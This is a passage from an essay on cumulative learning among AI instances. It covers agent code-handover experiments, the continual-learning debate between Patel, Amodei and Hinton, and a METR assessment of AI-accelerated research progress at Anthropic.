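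The researchers then replaced the first agent with a new one, which had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and they asked about symbols they couldn't work out. Some codes survived the change better than others. One pair of GPT 5.4 agents would have succeeded in 84.8% of rounds without the replacement, but succeeded in 97.0% with the newcomer. For one pair of Claude Opus 4.7 agents, the figures were 93.9% without the replacement and 54.5% with it.

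Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that never invented such a code, could partly learn one from Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a few strong instances might supply practices for many cheaper ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But the experiment covers only one handover, and accumulation would require later newcomers to improve the code and pass on their improvements.

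All of these populations are far smaller than 100,000 instances, and none of the experiments varied the number of agents to see how accumulation depends on it. The XferAgent results on shared notes come closest to such a test. Accuracy rose by about 7 or 8 percentage points when the number of contributing agents doubled from two to four, and again when it doubled to eight. That pattern fits logarithmic growth, but three results are too few to establish it, and the pool of experience doubled along with the number of agents.

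### Is continual learning the bottleneck?

Dwarkesh Patel regards the lack of continual learning as a bottleneck. An employee gets better at a job over months of practice and correction, while an instance starts each session with the same weights. He doubts that notes can make up the difference, and illustrates why with his story of the saxophone students. If he is right, α in Henrich's model would be high for many of the skills that matter at work. Running more instances would then get more work done without making the population much better at it.

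Dario Amodei thinks continual learning will turn out to be easier than it seems, in which case the bottleneck may not last long. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts and good notes can replace most weight updates. If so, the bottleneck may also matter less than Patel believes. The evidence for this is mixed, since the systems tested on Continual Learning Bench improved with experience but fell far short of the maximum gain.

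Others, such as Hinton, expect pooled learning to give AI a large advantage over humans. A person who works 2,000 hours a year needs 50 years to gain 100,000 hours of experience, while 100,000 instances gain as much in one hour. If training could put even a small part of this experience into the shared weights, every copy would soon have more than a person can get in a career.

This expectation is compatible with Patel's view, since he also foresees a base model that learns daily from its users. If he is right, removing the present bottleneck would bring a large gain. But hours of experience can overstate how much is learned. In the example of the one-hour problem, 100,000 hours produced a single lesson. The advantage would be greatest where instances do varied work and someone can tell which of them did it well.

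A population of AI instances could accumulate far less knowledge than its size suggests and still learn faster than people do. Human organisations also solve the same problems repeatedly, and employees leave without writing down what they know. Doubling the number of scientists does not double the rate of discovery. Which population learns faster depends on how much each member learns and how much of that the population retains.

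### Faster progress at Anthropic

Knowledge can also accumulate through research, even if deployed instances learn nothing from one another. An instance that helps design a better training method may not remember it the next day, but the method is used to train the next model, and every copy of that model benefits.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, indicates that this route is already important. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. AI has evidently contributed to a cumulative process even though deployed models lack continual learning.

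A laboratory is a good place for AI instances to accumulate knowledge. Its instances work for one company, so customer isolation is not an obstacle. Code and experimental results remain available after a session ends, and human researchers can remember what an instance forgets. Experiments also produce scores, which help people recognise the best method and build on it.

The estimate doesn't measure how efficiently the instances pool their discoveries. AI could double the pace of progress by writing code and running experiments faster, while people do most of the remembering. A doubling also doesn't imply that progress grows in proportion to the number of instances. If Anthropic used ten times as much AI labour to achieve it, for example, progress grew much less than the labour did. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

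METR's finding is also about well-specified tasks, where better results are relatively easy to tell from worse ones. Progress may be slower in work such as managing a company or advising a patient, where it can take years to find out which instance was worth copying.
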